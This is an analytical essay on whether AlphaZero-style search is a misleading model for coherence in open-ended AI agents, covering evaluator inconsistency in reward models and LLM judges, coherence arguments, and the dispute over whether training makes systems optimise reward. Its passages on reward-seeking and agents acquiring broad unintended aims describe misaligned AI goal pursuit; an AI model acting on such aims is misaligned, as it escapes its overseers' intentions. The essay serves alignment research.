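# Whether board-game search is a misleading model for coherence in open-ended agents

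## Search, learned evaluators and coherence

Many AI systems make decisions by search. They generate possible next steps, score what each would lead to, and take the one with the highest score. The scores usually come from a neural network that has learned to judge positions, plans or answers, and that sometimes gets them wrong. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go, combines search with such a network. Over a whole game, its moves look consistently aimed at winning. Some writers on advanced AI see such programs as a preview of more general agents, and expect those agents to pursue a single goal just as consistently.

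That expectation depends on where the single-mindedness comes from. The search may account for part of it and the game for the rest, because the game has exact rules and a win condition that determines, without anyone's judgement, when the game is over and who has won. An agent that runs a shop or drafts a policy paper instead has an open-ended task, meaning one with no complete formal criterion of success.

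A program that plans weekend trips has the same parts as a chess program and is easier to picture. Its *evaluator* takes a description of a trip and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how good the trip would be. Its *search* generates candidate trips, scores them with the evaluator, varies the promising ones and picks from the results. The traveller deals only with the *composite*, which is the search and evaluator considered as one decision-maker. The statement that the program "prefers the seaside" describes the composite, which can have properties that its evaluator lacks.

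An agent is *coherent* if its choices fit together as the pursuit of a single consistent ranking of outcomes. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) includes the standard illustration of how incoherence can lose someone money. Suppose a person prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. That person will pay a little to swap the apple for a quince, a little more to swap the quince for a pear, and more again to get the apple back, ending up with the original fruit and less money.

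Coherence arguments generalise from such cases to the claim that an agent risks losses of this kind unless its choices amount to maximising expected utility. Maximising expected utility means giving every outcome a value, weighting each value by the outcome's probability and taking the action with the highest average. The 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the general claim that agents that do not do this are liable to pursue dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. The dispute does not affect the fruit case, because the loss there is plain arithmetic.

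### One plan in two wordings

Numerical scores rule out circular preferences only among the things being scored. The trip planner's evaluator scores *descriptions* of trips, and one trip has many descriptions, so its preferences among trips can still be circular.

Suppose plan A is two nights by the sea. The evaluator gives it 0.7 in one wording and 0.5 in another, though both describe the same train, room and price. Plan B, two nights in a mountain hut, gets 0.6. An agent relies on these scores and will give up 0.05, in the same units, for any apparent improvement. It starts with plan A in the wording that scores 0.5.

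| Step | Plan held | Score | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, second wording | 0.5 | 0 |
| First swap | B | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Second swap | A, first wording | 0.7 | 0.10 |

Each swap appears to gain 0.1 for a fee of 0.05, so each looks worth making. After both swaps, the agent has the trip it began with and has lost 0.10 in fees. If someone then restates plan A in its second wording, the round can start again. Over ten rounds the fees would total 1.0, which is the full difference in value between the worst possible trip and the best.

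The evaluator ranks the three descriptions consistently, with scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, as any numerical scores would. But the highest and lowest scores both belong to plan A, so A ranks above plan B in one wording and below it in the other. Scores are guaranteed to rank outcomes consistently only if every description of an outcome gets the same score. Small differences between wordings need not change the order; if A had scored 0.7 and 0.65, it would have stayed ahead of B in either wording. The order can reverse when the spread between wordings exceeds the gap between plans, and a search that has discarded the bad candidates is left comparing plans with small gaps.

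The evaluator violates what decision theory calls the principle of invariance, which holds that a change in how someone describes a problem should not change the preference. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, reports that people often break this principle when its application is not obvious. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for language models that grade text, applies the same principle to machines: a robust grader should give a paraphrase the same score as the original.

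Learned evaluators can be inconsistent. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which are networks trained to score answers as people would, by altering their inputs in ways that should not have changed which of two answers was better. One leading model reversed its ranking of two answers after a change of a few words. On mathematics problems, swapping the format of the two answers cut a model's accuracy at picking the correct one from above 95% to 73%.

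Rewording the instructions has a similar effect on language models that grade text on request. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five such models the same grading tasks under five equivalent wordings. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. With the wording held fixed, repeated runs agreed at 0.89. Across wordings, average agreement fell to between 0.47 and 0.69 when the model checked an answer against a reference or evidence, and to between 0.26 and 0.39 on subjective and open-ended qualities. Human graders using the same reworded instructions agreed at 0.80. The models are older than the best of late 2026, so the figures may overstate the problem today. The exact figures matter less here than the finding that scores were less stable when there was less to check them against.

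A composite can be steadier than this. If the trip planner's search compares all three descriptions and takes the highest score, it chooses plan A at 0.7 and refuses both swaps. If it averages over wordings instead, plan A scores 0.6, level with B, and the planner again has no reason to pay for a swap. Either way the composite has *imposed coherence*, meaning coherence that comes from its search and design and that its evaluator lacks on its own. Subasic and colleagues obtained the same kind of benefit by pooling a model's verdicts over several wordings. Wu and colleagues trained the evaluator itself to give paraphrases similar scores. On ordinary chat questions, this roughly halved the accuracy lost to altered inputs, from 15.3 percentage points to 7.9, but accuracy on the unaltered questions fell from 93.6% to 90.5%.

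Imposed coherence covers only the descriptions the composite has considered. If a new wording of plan B scored 0.75, the planner that takes the highest score would again pay for a swap. The two designs also rank the plans differently, with A ahead in one and tied with B in the other, and the evaluator's scores don't show which ranking of the trips is right.

### Coherent about what?

Whether a composite is coherent is separate from what it prefers. A trip planner that always ranked the more expensive trip above the cheaper one would be coherent, because no sequence of swaps could exploit it, but it would be useless to a traveller who wanted a rest.

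Board games hide this distinction because the win condition settles both matters. It ranks results consistently, and the ranking is the one the programmers intended. It also provides ground truth, a measure of success that does not depend on the evaluator, so observers would notice within a few games if a chess program coherently played to lose. When a program's win rate rises, an observer can reasonably conclude that its moves fit together and aim at winning.

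Without a final score, evidence that an evaluator is consistent does not show that it is correct. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) ran 25 language models as graders on 880 items under paired wordings. On all four tasks, rewording changed verdicts by more than the models' run-to-run noise, and the effect was largest when the models rated summaries from one to five. Correctness needs a separate test because, as the researchers point out, a model that gives the same wrong verdict under both wordings on every item gets a perfect stability score of 1.0.

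*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between kinds of error in language models. It splits a model's error into bias, its consistent lean towards a particular wrong result, and variance, its scatter from one attempt to the next. Consistent pursuit of the wrong goal would show up as bias. When the researchers averaged groups of up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini to a set of science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group, and bias did not change. In this experiment, imposing consistency from outside by averaging did not change the answer on which the model settled.

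Hägele and colleagues note two limits that apply directly to agents outside games. Averaging over attempts requires a situation that can be reset, and actions in the world often cannot be undone. Bias can be defined only relative to a known target, so they measured it on multiple-choice questions and on code with automatic tests. On an open-ended task, an observer can still see whether an agent's choices vary, but needs a standard from outside the task to say how far they are from the right ones.

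The distinction is also relevant to a dispute about what chess programs show. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect superhuman AI to cause human extinction by default, uses the chess engine Stockfish as its example of goal-oriented behaviour in the essay *The Problem*. The essay notes that Stockfish "consistently and relentlessly pursues" winning and adapts to any obstacle, and it expects the same tenacity from AI that can complete long and complex tasks. *Chess bots do not have goals*, an essay of February 2026, objects that "trying to win" describes such a program only within the set of legal chess moves. The program does not bait weak opponents or seek out extra games. Many different rankings of real-world outcomes look like "trying to win" when legal moves are the only options, but only a few of them would still look that way if other actions were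 available.

A MIRI staff member replied in the comments that the chess example is only an existence proof that a machine can pursue one end over many steps at a superhuman level. This defence is fair and concedes little, but it leaves open whether a composite would keep to one end where nobody has written a win condition, and what that end would be.

### Whether coherence implies a goal

Some arguments about advanced AI are meant to work without the example of chess. According to these arguments, a very capable agent will not leave itself open to needless losses, so it will be coherent and therefore act to maximise expected utility, and agents that do this pursue goals single-mindedly. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed the last step in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018).

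Shah argues that any agent can be described as maximising a utility function. For every possible history of the world, the function gives 1 if the agent takes the action it would in fact take after that history, and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises this function perfectly, whatever it does. A robot that only twitches is therefore a utility maximiser, and so is an agent that always picks the option beginning with the letter "A", though neither has a goal in the ordinary sense. So we can't predict anything about an agent's behaviour from knowing only that it maximises some utility function.

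The construction works because it treats whole histories as the outcomes. Even the agent in the two-wordings example would count as coherent, since it might have wanted the history in which it pays twice and keeps plan A. Coherence is a stricter requirement if outcomes are states of the world at a given time, but Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's preferences must be about such states. He makes an exception for an agent that maximises an explicitly represented utility function, which he would expect to be goal-directed most of the time. A chess program comes close to this, since its programmers wrote wins and losses into it.

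Katja Grace, the main author of the AI Impacts page, answered him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She accepts that a coherent agent without goals is logically possible, but objects that the practical question is how probable such an agent is, and that an agent an observer can *describe* as coherent may still be incoherent inside. She imagines an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, and then takes $1 off for agreeing to come only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for what it had at $5. An observer could invent a preference that fits these purchases. But if the program's only goals are a good membership and more money for its user, and it weighs the two differently from one decision to the next, then it is wasting money by its own standards, which creates a reason for change.

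Grace describes three ways coherence could increase: the agent may reform itself, its designers or the process that selects it may favour a more coherent version, or coherent rivals may outcompete it. She thinks reform would tend to produce an agent much like the original but less conflicted, and therefore more effective at whatever it already leaned towards. She does not claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and observes that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. AI Impacts adds that an agent can reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough for the problem to matter, is motivated by that loss to become coherent, and can change its own preferences.

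Shah is right about what follows from coherence alone, and Grace does not dispute it. Her point applies especially to composites, because their internals can be partly inspected. If the trip planner pays twice, its designer can see that the cause is contradictory scores from the evaluator, not a preference for paying twice, and has an obvious motive to add search or averaging. But if reform leaves an agent close to where it started, this pressure to reform will make a composite more consistent without making it more correct. A trip planner with a slight preference for expensive trips could end up with a firm one.

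### What board games suggest

Interest in search goes well beyond safety debates. On 10 March 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, marked ten years since AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat the Go champion Lee Sae Dol. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) wrote that AlphaGo's search and planning techniques, combined with the world models of the company's Gemini system and the use of specialised tools, "will prove to be critical for AGI" (artificial general intelligence). AlphaProof, which applies AlphaZero's methods to mathematical proof, offers some support for this view. But Hassabis was forecasting capability, and he did not address whether a general system built this way would be coherent, or what it would be coherent about.

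The record of board games nevertheless invites conclusions on both points. Five of them are specific enough to check against systems whose ground truth is weaker than that of chess:

1. **Search makes choices more consistent than the evaluator is.** A chess program can look past a position that its evaluator misjudges and see what actually follows.
2. **More search brings the composite closer to its goal.** Given more time per move, game programs generally play better.
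3. **Training on search results removes the evaluator's errors.** AlphaZero's network learned from games that its own search had played, and grew stronger as it did so.
4. **The composite pursues one objective, known from its design.** For a chess program, anyone can read that objective in the rules.
5. **A strong composite cannot be cheaply exploited.** It is hard to imagine a weak player with a reliable trick against a program that beats every champion.

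## AlphaZero and the win condition

AlphaZero grew out of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind introduced in 2017. Earlier versions had first trained on human games, but AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself, beginning with random moves (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaZero applies almost the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) reports that it won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish.

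Both programs use a neural network f that takes a board position s and returns two outputs, (p, v) = f(s). The *policy* p gives each legal move a probability, which is a first guess at how promising the move is. The *value* v is a number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win) that estimates how the game will end for the player to move. This value is what the report has so far called the evaluator.

AlphaGo Zero's network plays good Go without search. When Silver and colleagues had it play its most probable move each turn, it reached 3,055 on the Elo scale of playing strength, just below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time, so a gap of 2,130, taken literally, means that the network alone would win fewer than one in 100,000 games.

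### From a position to a move

The search is a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each branch of the tree is a move, and the program keeps three numbers for it. The *prior* P is the probability that the policy gave the move, the visit count N is how often the search has gone down that branch, and Q is the average of the values found beyond it. The search proceeds in rounds called simulations, and each simulation has three steps:

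1. *Selection.* From the current position, the search follows the move with the highest Q + U, where U is a bonus for exploration. It does the same in the next position, and so on until it arrives at one that it has not evaluated before. At the opponent's turns the signs flip, so a value of +0.6 for one side is −0.6 for the other.
2. *Expansion.* The network evaluates the new position once. The policy provides priors for the moves available there, and the value becomes the result of the simulation.
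3. *Averaging.* The program adds one to N for every move on the path and updates each Q to include the new value.

The exploration bonus for a move is

U = c × P × √(visits to all moves in the position) / (1 + N)

where the constant c sets how much the search explores. A move with a high prior starts with a large bonus, which shrinks as visits to that move accumulate. The priors therefore steer the search at the beginning, and the averages gradually take over. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits. During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move and AlphaZero 800.

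AlphaZero averaged its evaluations of many positions, whereas Stockfish and other chess programs of the time assumed that each side would choose its best-scoring move and carried that one score back to the current position. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) argues that this second method also carries back the evaluator's largest errors. The search tends to pick positions that the evaluator badly overrates. Averaging lets errors in opposite directions cancel, which is one source of imposed coherence. It does not remove an error that the evaluator repeats across a family of positions, just as averaging o4-mini's answers left its bias unchanged.

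AlphaGo Zero also averaged over descriptions of a single position. A Go board is equivalent to its rotations and mirror images, eight views in all, but a network may score them differently, as the trip planner's evaluator did with two wordings. AlphaGo Zero therefore rotated or reflected each position at random before evaluating it. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns only move forward and castling differs between kingside and queenside. AlphaZero dropped the step for all three games and still won 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero, so a stronger program could do without whatever coherence the step added across the eight views.

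### Learning from finished games

Training starts with random weights, so the first games are close to random play. The program plays both sides and runs a search for every move until the game ends. It then stores each position with two targets. One is π, the share of visits that the search gave to each move. The other is z, the final result for the player to move: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the quantity

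l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared difference between the predicted and actual results. The term −Σ π log p, a sum over the moves, is smallest when the policy matches the search's visit shares. The last term penalises large weights to discourage the network from memorising its training games.

A better network guides better searches, which produce better games to learn from. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and in Silver and colleagues' first report on AlphaZero, the chess version played 44 million in nine hours. The policy learns to predict in one step what the search needed hundreds of simulations to find. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has used this cycle as a model for training systems on tasks that have no win condition. In the games, though, the value estimate is trained on z, the game's result, which the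 rules determine.

### Where the win condition enters

The win condition defines AlphaZero's objective, since the value estimates the expected result and the search favours moves for which that estimate is high. The rules of chess rank a win above a draw and a draw above a loss, but they don't set the spacing between these results. The programmers did that by scoring them as +1, 0 and −1, which makes a certain draw worth exactly as much as an even chance of winning or losing. A different spacing would have given a program that was just as coherent but took more risks, or fewer.

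When a simulation in AlphaZero's search reaches the end of a game, the program scores the position by the rules instead of using the network's estimate. A checkmate, for example, counts as −1 for the mated side. AlphaZero also uses the rules to work out which position follows from each move, whereas a later program, MuZero, learned a model of this.

In training, the win condition supplies the label that corrects the evaluator. The game result z does not depend on the evaluator's estimate v, so when a network overrates some kind of position, the results repeatedly contradict its estimates. AlphaGo Zero also used results to choose between networks, replacing the current best network only if a newly trained one won more than 55% of 400 games against it.

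AlphaGo Zero scored games by the rules, except when it resigned. To save computing time, it resigned when the search's value fell below a threshold. The label for a resigned game therefore came from the program's own evaluation, so a network that wrongly scored a type of position as lost could have kept training on its own mistake. To prevent this, Silver and colleagues had the program play 10% of its games to the end regardless. They set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would be in games the program could have won.

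A program can use a win condition in these ways only if the condition is exact. Under the scoring rules people use for Go, the result is not well defined if play stops before the borders between territories are settled. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained under Tromp-Taylor rules, a formal version that avoids the problem. For chess and shogi, AlphaZero's designers capped game length and counted games that exceeded the cap as draws. So even for board games, the programmers had to decide how to score some cases before every game had a defined result.

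### The true value of a position

An evaluator can be wrong only if there is a right answer. Every position in chess and Go has one, because both are finite games in which two players have exactly opposed interests and can see the whole board.

The proof works backwards from the end of the game. In a terminal state, the rules determine the result. One move earlier, the player to move can choose the best available result, so that position has a definite value too. Measured from White's side, it is the highest value among the next positions if White is to move, and the lowest if Black is. Repeating this step eventually covers every position, because no game can go on forever. In AlphaZero's version of chess, repeated positions or 50 moves without progress end the game in a draw, and AlphaGo Zero's games stop after 722 moves. A "position" here includes whatever the rules depend on, such as how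 often the same position has already occurred. The value this procedure gives a position is its *true value*, the result if both sides play perfectly from there.

Programmers have carried out this calculation for chess endings with six pieces or fewer, and programs such as Stockfish can look up the best move in the resulting tables. Nobody can do it for the whole game, which has about 10⁴⁷ positions according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games. Many players believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, but nobody has proved it. The true value still exists, so the evaluator has a definite error, which is the difference between the true value and v.

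In smaller games, researchers can compare a program's play with the right answers. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, did this for Connect Four and Chomp, in which players take bites from a chocolate bar and try to avoid a poisoned square. AlphaZero's standard method produced strong but not perfect play in both games.

The true value of a chess position is always −1, 0 or +1, so a value such as +0.6 can never equal it. The network learns to predict the average result of games between earlier copies of itself, which are imperfect players. A value of +0.6 may be quite accurate as a forecast of such games, but it differs from the result of perfect play by 0.4 if the position is really a win and by 1.6 if it is really a loss. The weekend trips have no comparable true value, because a trip has no final position that a rule scores, and so there is nothing to work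 backwards from.

### A mate that the evaluator missed

In a small example, the rules of the game correct the network's evaluation, first in the search and then in training. White can play move *a* or move *b*. The network scores the position after *a* at +0.6 and the position after *b* at +0.2, both from White's side. Its policy gives *a* a prior of 0.9 and *b* a prior of 0.1. But Black can reply to *a* with checkmate, so the true value of *a* is −1.

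Let c be 1, let Q start at 0 for unvisited moves, and suppose the search tries the mating reply as soon as it looks beyond *a*. The search begins with *a*, the move with the higher prior.

| Simulation | Q + U for *a* | Q + U for *b* | Path | Value returned | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | (start) | *a* | +0.6 | *a*: +0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05 | 0 + 0.10 = 0.10 | *a*, then mate | −1 | *a*: −0.20 |
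| 3 | −0.20 + 0.42 = 0.22 | 0 + 0.14 = 0.14 | *a*, then mate | −1 | *a*: −0.47 |
| 4 | −0.47 + 0.39 = −0.08 | 0 + 0.17 = 0.17 | *b* | +0.2 | *b*: +0.20 |

After three visits to *a*, two of them ending in mate, the average for *a* is (0.6 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.47, and the search switches to *b*. If the average for *b* stays at 0.2, simulations 4 to 10 all go to *b*. The eleventh returns to *a*, because its exploration bonus has grown with the total number of visits, and reaches the mate again. After 20 visits to *a*, 19 of them ending in mate, the average would be −0.92.

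The evaluator still scores *a* at +0.6, but the composite no longer acts on that score because the rules have returned −1 often enough to outweigh it. A program that carried back only the best-scoring line would have dropped *a* to −1 as soon as it found the mate. Averaging reacts more slowly, but it dampens the evaluator's errors.

Training then changes the network. Suppose the search stops after ten simulations, with three visits to *a* and seven to *b*. Training moves the policy from 0.9 and 0.1 towards the visit shares, 0.3 and 0.7. It also changes the value of the position after *a* if games pass through it. Some will, because during training AlphaZero picks moves in proportion to their visits, so it still sometimes plays *a*.

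When Black answers with mate, White's result is −1 and the squared error is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the predicted value. If White lost nine in ten such games and won the tenth because Black missed the mate, the value with the smallest average error would be −0.8. The next search from this position would then start with a low score for *a*, without having to find the mate first.

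The correction was easy because the mate was one reply away. If the mate came at the end of a long sequence of low-prior moves, 800 simulations might never reach it. If the training games never reached it either, the +0.6 score would remain uncorrected. Researchers have measured remaining inconsistencies in engines that follow AlphaZero's design.

### Play that reveals the objective

Suppose a Go program can choose between a move that wins by 20 points with probability 0.95 and one that wins by half a point with probability 0.99. A program that maximises its expected lead would probably choose the first move. AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning, so it would choose the second. In several chess games against Stockfish, AlphaZero sacrificed pieces for long-term advantage. A program that valued pieces for their own sake would avoid such sacrifices.

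AlphaGo also gave up points without making a win any safer. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, trace its weak endgame moves to the win-or-lose reward. When the chance of winning is close to 0 or 100%, a good move and one that loses points without changing the winner leave that chance almost the same, and both moves earn the same reward.

They tested this explanation by changing the target. Their program, SAI, is built on an open copy of AlphaGo Zero and predicts the chance of winning as a function of x, the number of bonus points that the player receives:

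chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

Here α is the expected lead on the board and β measures how certain that lead is. When a game is nearly decided, the curve is flat at x = 0, and all reasonable moves get almost the same score. SAI can instead evaluate moves on a steeper part of the curve, as if it needed a larger lead to win. At the extreme setting, it treats every position as balanced and tries to gain every point it can. On a 9×9 board, SAI beat a professional-level player after conceding six extra points.

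The program used the same kind of search as AlphaGo Zero and differed mainly in how it modelled and scored the result. This is good evidence that AlphaGo's win condition, rather than search itself, was the reason it did not play for extra points.

The win condition explains less about how AlphaGo played when it was losing. After falling behind in the fourth game against Lee Sae Dol, AlphaGo began to play moves that made no sense to observers. *Wishful Thinking* (Kierulf, 2016) describes moves 87 and 161 as threats that Lee could easily refute and that lost AlphaGo points or future opportunities. Someone determined to win from behind would look for complications in which a strong opponent might go wrong. A likely explanation is that when every move has a poor chance of winning, the real differences between moves are smaller than the evaluator's errors, so the errors determine which move it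 chooses. This version of AlphaGo preceded AlphaZero but also aimed only to win, and that exact objective did not make its play look single-minded in every position.

The early games of AlphaGo Zero are another reason not to infer the objective directly from the rules. After three hours of training, its play concentrated on capturing stones, much like a human beginner's. The win condition and the search, at 1,600 simulations per move, were the same as at the end of training. After 70 hours, its games were balanced and involved several battles at once, and White won one game by half a point.

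### Whether AlphaZero optimises the win

The essayist Gwern Branwen and the AI safety researcher Alex Turner have argued online about what a system like AlphaZero optimises, a debate that goes back to Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. Reward is the numerical signal that training uses to strengthen some behaviours and weaken others; in AlphaZero it is the result z. Turner argues that training on a reward does not, in general, produce a system that seeks the reward. He defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A 2023 note limits the essay to training methods that do not plan with a model of their environment.

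Branwen regards AlphaZero as a large exception, and thinks that systems which plan and search matter most. He argues that a tree search, if it runs long enough, works out the complete game tree, in which every line ends in a terminal state with its true result. The network's mistakes then no longer affect the outcome. Such a system will give up pieces, or accept a smaller lead, whenever that improves the result. In Branwen's view, the network is only a cache for the search, a store of answers that saves time without changing what the program computes.

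Turner replies that learning an evaluator from a reward and searching with that evaluator does not make the whole system optimise the reward. The system might be optimising something that correlated with reward during training, such as winning, capturing pieces or something stranger. He grants that a system would be optimising reward if most of its power came from searching on the reward itself, but denies that AlphaZero works this way.

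Branwen's argument is weaker as an account of any program that has been run, because real programs can search only a limited number of positions. In chess, AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second. At that rate, visiting 10⁴⁷ positions once each would take more than 10³⁴ years. In the opening, a search of 800 simulations will almost never reach the end of a game, so practically every value it averages comes from the network. The composite then picks the move with the best *estimated* result, and no feasible amount of extra search guarantees that the estimate is right.

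Comparing the network to a cache also gives it too much credit. The network returns a value for any position, including those no search has examined, while a cache returns only answers that were computed earlier. Search added 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero, but this does not save the argument, because most of the values in those searches also came from the network.

Silver and colleagues published a search trace for one position from AlphaZero's match with Stockfish. It shows how AlphaZero's choice of move developed as the search grew from 100 simulations to 1,000,000. AlphaZero considered one pawn move, 30. c6, but eventually played another, 30. d5. With less time, a program with the same network and win condition might have chosen differently.

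Turner's account does not easily explain how play changed over the course of training. It fits the program that chased captures after three hours, since capturing stones often goes along with winning. But the habit faded as game results kept going against it. The mature programs sacrificed pieces and settled for half-point wins, which would be hard to explain if capturing had remained an aim of the composite. Late in a game, the search also reaches terminal states, where it works on the reward itself, and this is the condition Turner set.

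AlphaZero cannot settle the part of the dispute about seeking reward for its own sake. Turner's definition requires a choice between getting the reward and completing the task. In chess, no legal move earns the +1 reward without winning the game, so a system that sought the reward would play identically to one that sought the win.

A narrower description than either side's fits the evidence better. AlphaZero chooses moves by their estimated result. It replaces an estimate with the true result where the search reaches the end of the game, and in training it adjusts its estimates towards the results of finished games. How closely it optimises for winning depends on how much of the game these corrections cover. Branwen's argument about unlimited search is sound for chess because every line of play ends in a terminal state. A trip planner with unlimited search would choose the trip its evaluator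 scored highest, because the search would never reach a true result to replace that score.

### Goals that stop at the edge of the board

Even if AlphaZero optimises the win, it does so only on the board. Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg built a general argument on this fact in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (2020). They start from a common philosophical model in which action requires both beliefs and desires. In their sense, an agent desires something if it is disposed to do whatever it believes will bring that thing about, whether or not it feels anything. They call a desire *productive* to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because, combined with the belief that there is salad nearby, it produces a desire to eat the salad. On this account, AlphaZero desires only a winning position on its board, so it does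 not look for opponents to play more matches against.

Jebari and Lundborg then argue that such a system cannot widen its own goals. An agent can acquire new beliefs by checking them against the world, but the world does not confirm or refute desires in the same way. A new desire must come from an old one or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection. AlphaZero's desire for a winning position can lead to a narrower desire, such as to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not to a desire to make paper clips, however good AlphaZero becomes at chess. A machine that wanted as many paper clips as possible, by contrast, might learn chess if that helped. Jebari and Lundborg conclude that a specialised agent cannot turn into a general one by improving itself. They accept that people could build a general agent on purpose but think it unlikely that anyone would build one by mistake,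 though they do not argue this last point at length.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to some of Jebari and Lundborg's vocabulary, noting that a definition of desire loose enough to include thermostats could also include rocks. His more serious objection is that they fail to distinguish two ways of acquiring a desire. An agent can reason its way from an old aim to a new one that serves it, or it can gain an aim because something modifies it. An AI that learns to play the video game *StarCraft* begins training with no desires and ends up with a desire to win because the training algorithm changed its parameters. Whether that goal emerged from within the agent depends on whether the training algorithm counts as part of the agent, which Ngo regards as an arbitrary choice.

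AlphaZero's history supports Ngo. Its network started with random weights and no tendency to win, and training on game results produced one. Jebari and Lundborg could answer that training is an outside influence, which their argument allows. They say something similar about natural selection, which they compare to a programmer. But this answer makes their argument much less reassuring, because developers train AI systems all the time.

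That conclusion does hold for AlphaZero as DeepMind built it. AlphaZero trained only on positions, moves and results, and its search can select only legal moves. In a system trained on many kinds of practical tasks, the same process could produce much broader aims, and there would be no win condition to correct them.

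## Remaining errors in Leela Chess Zero and KataGo

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but other programmers have built public programs on the same design, including Leela Chess Zero for chess and KataGo for Go. Both play at a superhuman level. Search and self-play should be most likely to remove an evaluator's errors in games like these, because exact rules score every finished game. Yet researchers have found positions in which Leela's evaluations contradict each other, and a strategy that beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs.

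### Contradictions without an answer key

Nobody can calculate the true value of most chess positions, so nobody can mark Leela's scores right or wrong one at a time. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, compared the scores with one another instead. The rules of chess imply that certain pairs of positions are equally good. If a program scores such a pair differently, at least one of the scores is wrong, even if nobody knows which. They used four checks:

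- *Board transformations.* In a position without pawns or castling, direction has no meaning, so rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
- *Position mirroring.* Giving White's set-up to Black and Black's to White produces the same game with the colours exchanged.
- *Forced moves.* When a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the outcome.
- *Recommended moves.* Playing the move that the program itself rates best should leave its score about where it was.

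The last three checks used 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. Positions without pawns are rare in such games, so the board-transformation check used 200,000 randomly generated ones with eight pieces each. The result recorded for each position was the largest difference in score among its rotated and reflected versions. Leela's scores run from −1 to +1, like AlphaZero's. By default, Leela searched 400 nodes (positions in the search tree) for each score, which is enough for superhuman play.

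| Check | Positions | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A difference of 0.05 is small on a scale where a win and a loss are 2 apart. A small change in score after a recommended move is also legitimate, because each move removes some uncertainty about the result. But about 1,200 of the pawnless positions had scores more than 0.25 apart, which is harder to excuse because both scores were for the same position, viewed from different sides of the board.

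Evaluating a board and its rotation differently does not directly harm Leela's play, since no legal move rotates the board. But inconsistent evaluations before and after a move can lose games. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's winning chance at 68% and recommended a rook move. After Black made that move, Leela's estimate was 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate. The search had not corrected the error, so it affected the composite's decision.

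### How far search removes the contradictions

Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of search. With a single node, which amounts to no search, 11.2% of positions showed a difference above 0.25. That fell to 0.2% with 400 nodes and 0.03% with 3,200 nodes. Searching 3,200 nodes therefore removed more than 99% of the large contradictions. This strongly supports the view that search imposes coherence, making a program more consistent than its evaluator.

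Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 nodes to 3,200, cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. Plotted on logarithmic scales, failures against search form nearly a straight line, which means each doubling of the search divides the failures by a roughly constant number, between 1.4 and 1.9. If the trend continues, failures will keep getting rarer but never stop, and each further reduction by the same factor will take twice as much computing as the one before.

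Fluri and colleagues used Stockfish to separate the contribution of search from that of the evaluator. The version they tested could score positions with either a neural network or an older formula written by human experts. To match Leela's strength, Stockfish needed about 81,000 nodes with the network and about 4.1 million with the formula. At these settings, the formula version was more consistent. 1.6% of its recommended moves changed the score by more than 0.25, compared with 5.1% for the network version.

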